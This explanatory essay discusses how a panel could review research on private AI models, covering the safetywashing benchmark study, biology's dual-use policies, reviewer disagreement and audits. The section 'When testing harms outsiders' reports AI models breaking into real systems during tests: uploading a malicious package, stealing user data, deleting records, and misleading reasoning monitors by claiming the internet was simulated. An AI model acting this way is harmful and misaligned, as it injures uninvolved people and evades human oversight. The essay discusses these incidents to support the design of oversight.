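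*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends similar controls for AI systems that do research, including access limited to verified users and purposes, logging, audits and institutional review. It also warns that broadly suppressing these capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research. The panel should probably approve the evaluation under the conditions above, but it should probably refuse if the rule on deleting the retrained model is left out.

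### An efficiency project described as safety research

Another team wants to study the private model's activations to find calculations it could skip without changing its answers. In its application, the team describes this as safety research because models that are cheaper to run would make safety monitoring cheaper. If the method cut the computing needed for each answer by 30%, a developer could do about 43% more monitoring for the same money. But the developer could instead spend the savings on making its models more powerful.

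The possible harm is that AI's abilities advance faster than the means of controlling them. Not everyone would call faster progress a harm, since it could also lead to earlier medical discoveries. The phrase "public good" does not settle the question, so the panel would have to decide. The panel also could not know in advance how developers would use the savings.

Applicants can make this kind of project look safer than it is by choosing a convenient test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far popular safety tests simply measured general ability. The title is the paper's term for passing off improvements in ability as improvements in safety.

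The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which combined its results on ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on those tests. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

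| Test | What a good result means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions; also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
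| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The top five safety tests in the table therefore correlated more closely with general ability than the ability tests did with each other. A company could improve its scores on these safety tests just by training a larger model.

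These results come from models such as Llama 3, which are several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. A test can also be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. For example, a model needs accurate knowledge to give true answers reliably, even if that knowledge also makes it more capable. Finally, a comparison between models cannot show how a particular project would change one of them.

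Ren and colleagues give an example of this last point. The Brier score measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure of the same property had a correlation of only 20.1%. But the researchers accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing methods on a single model.

They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would turn out to be independent of ability, so a panel would struggle to judge this from an application alone. The panel could ask the team to try its method on an open-weight model first and report safety and ability before and after. If a monitor went from catching 80% of hidden mistakes to 90% at the same cost, with no change in the main model's ability, the safety claim would be convincing. A result that mainly made the model faster would be useful engineering, but it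 wouldn't support the safety claim.

Conditions on publication would do little good here. Keeping the method secret would leave the host developer with all the commercial benefit, while publishing it would speed up every developer's work. The panel should probably refuse access to the private model unless the team could show a specific gain in monitoring that it couldn't achieve with an open model.

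### How biology combines benefit and risk

Biologists have worked on a similar problem for more than 20 years. They call research "dual-use" if its methods or findings can be used both to protect and to harm. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported a modified mousepox virus that killed even immunised mice. Other scientists feared that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier.

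In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that they seldom found such papers. Nature's publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them for that reason. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra security review.

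As with the British accreditation figures, these numbers could mean that dangerous work was rare or that the reviewers were bad at recognising it. Rappert also points out that the early frameworks set out who should assess research, but not how to compare a possible future attack with a possible future treatment.

American reviews of government-funded research were also rare. A 2017 framework called for extra scrutiny of proposals to create more dangerous versions of viruses that might cause a pandemic. By January 2023 the government had reviewed three such proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, found it unclear how officials reviewed and approved these proposals, and warned of other gaps in the policy.

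A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In June the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for the affected projects until the new policy was in place, according to GAO. The U.S. government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

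The new policy bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if the results could seriously damage society. Research that only might have this result can receive funding after review. The researchers and a committee at their institution must first write a risk-benefit assessment that includes a plan for reducing the risks. An independent body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days, and must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

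The plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce the dangerous result. Researchers therefore can't get approval for prohibited work just by promising to do it in a secure laboratory. If they unexpectedly find that they may be doing such work, they must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

An AI panel could use a similar structure, refusing a small class of projects outright, weighing benefit against harm in doubtful cases and applying only the ordinary conditions to the rest. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends much the same for biology, with standard screening questions in ethics forms, quick review of low-risk projects and a national panel for difficult ones.

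The American policy would not settle the case of the biological evaluation, though, because it prohibits purely computational research only when it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Officials will instead form a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, as discussed in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for assessing a model's capabilities, its intended use and safer alternatives before research begins, and reviewing them throughout.

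It is too early to know how well the new policy works, because funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

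### Reviewers who disagree

Experienced reviewers can reach very different conclusions even when they use a detailed form. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experts and 49 students to assess up to four real student projects each. The projects included using insects to spread protective viruses among crops and engineering bacteria to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Reviewers answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the risk from one to five and chose among eight ways of managing it.

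For two projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the measures to take. They mostly agreed that nobody needed to stop or redesign the work, but on the other six measures they agreed only 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did. Their estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be dual-use ranged from 3% to 100%.

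These figures may exaggerate the problem. The experts worked alone and could not question the applicants, and the researchers had deliberately picked borderline projects. But an AI panel would spend most of its time on borderline projects.

Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted the team to stop, or at least to seriously consider stopping. If a quarter of all experts shared this worry, a randomly chosen group of five would include none of them 24% of the time. The voting rule would also matter, because the British Panel requires unanimity when it decides by correspondence. If everyone with this worry voted against the project, four randomly chosen members would approve it only 32% of the time, so the result would depend heavily on who received the application.

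Institutions also differ in which experiments they review. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed American biosafety staff on whether their workplaces reviewed experiments that the official dual-use policy did not cover. About 52% of those in academic institutions said yes, compared with 28% in commercial ones. If every AI developer ran its own harm test, researchers could take a rejected project to a company with a less strict test.

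Greene and colleagues suggest several improvements that an AI panel could easily adopt. Members should write down their views before discussing them, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway everyone. They should also name the harm they fear and explain how it would happen, because a vague objection such as "this could be misused" is hard to discuss. The panel can check a specific claim, such as that published activations would let people remove the safety training from a particular open-weight model.

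### When testing harms outsiders

An AI project can harm people before it produces any findings, because an AI agent can act while researchers are testing it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

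In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

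Developers need to know before releasing a model whether it can carry out cyberattacks, so these tests had an obvious public benefit and the project would easily have passed the purpose test. Output checking would have come too late, and the supposedly closed environment itself failed.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A panel should therefore require someone outside the team to try to reach the internet from the test environment before the model starts. Because these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, the panel should also require live monitoring and name a person with the power to stop the test.

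Checking the model's reasoning afterwards would not be enough. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old records, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by its claim that the internet was simulated. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happened worked reliably. Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to predict misbehaviour this serious, so a panel could not safely rely on a model's good record.

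Some tests may need the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A panel should require a good reason for such access and limit which sites the model can reach.

Harm on this scale appears to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious as these four. But the victims had no part in the research, and an application form that covered only privacy and publication would not have prompted anyone to consider them.

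### Anyone can write a good purpose

Applicants can state any purpose they like, as they can in the British test. The efficiency team can describe its work as safety research, and somebody who wants dangerous biological information can call the project an evaluation. The test would then stop only applicants who stated their real purpose or filled in the form badly.

But a written purpose is also useful after approval, because auditors can compare it with what the researchers did. If the biological team started asking about a pathogen that wasn't in its application, the developer could point to a clear breach without having to argue about what the team should have known. Such an audit could be more thorough than the British checks on live projects, because the developer's systems could record every question and every change to the model.

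False statements also need to have consequences. Under the U.S. government's new policy, researchers must state in writing whether their work might be dangerous, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which they say it isn't. If it audited that many at random, somebody who lied on three applications would have about a 58% chance of having at least one of them audited. A researcher who lies can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a material condition of federal payment, so a dishonest institution could face a fraud claim.

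The UK Statistics Authority may tell accredited processors when it suspends a researcher or withdraws their accreditation. AI developers would need a similar arrangement, or a team that had misled one company could apply to another.

Audits work only if the application is specific. The efficiency team could do everything it promised and still mainly help companies build more powerful models, and no auditor could prove that this had been the motive. The panel should make the team commit to a measurable result, such as a monitor that catches more hidden mistakes at the same cost. If the team never tested the monitor, an auditor could then show that it had not pursued its stated purpose.

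Sanctions also come too late when the harm is irreversible. A five-year ban doesn't remove a dangerous method from the internet or recover stolen weights. For projects that could cause this kind of harm, the panel should consider what anyone could do with the results and refuse if the danger is too great, even if it believes the application.
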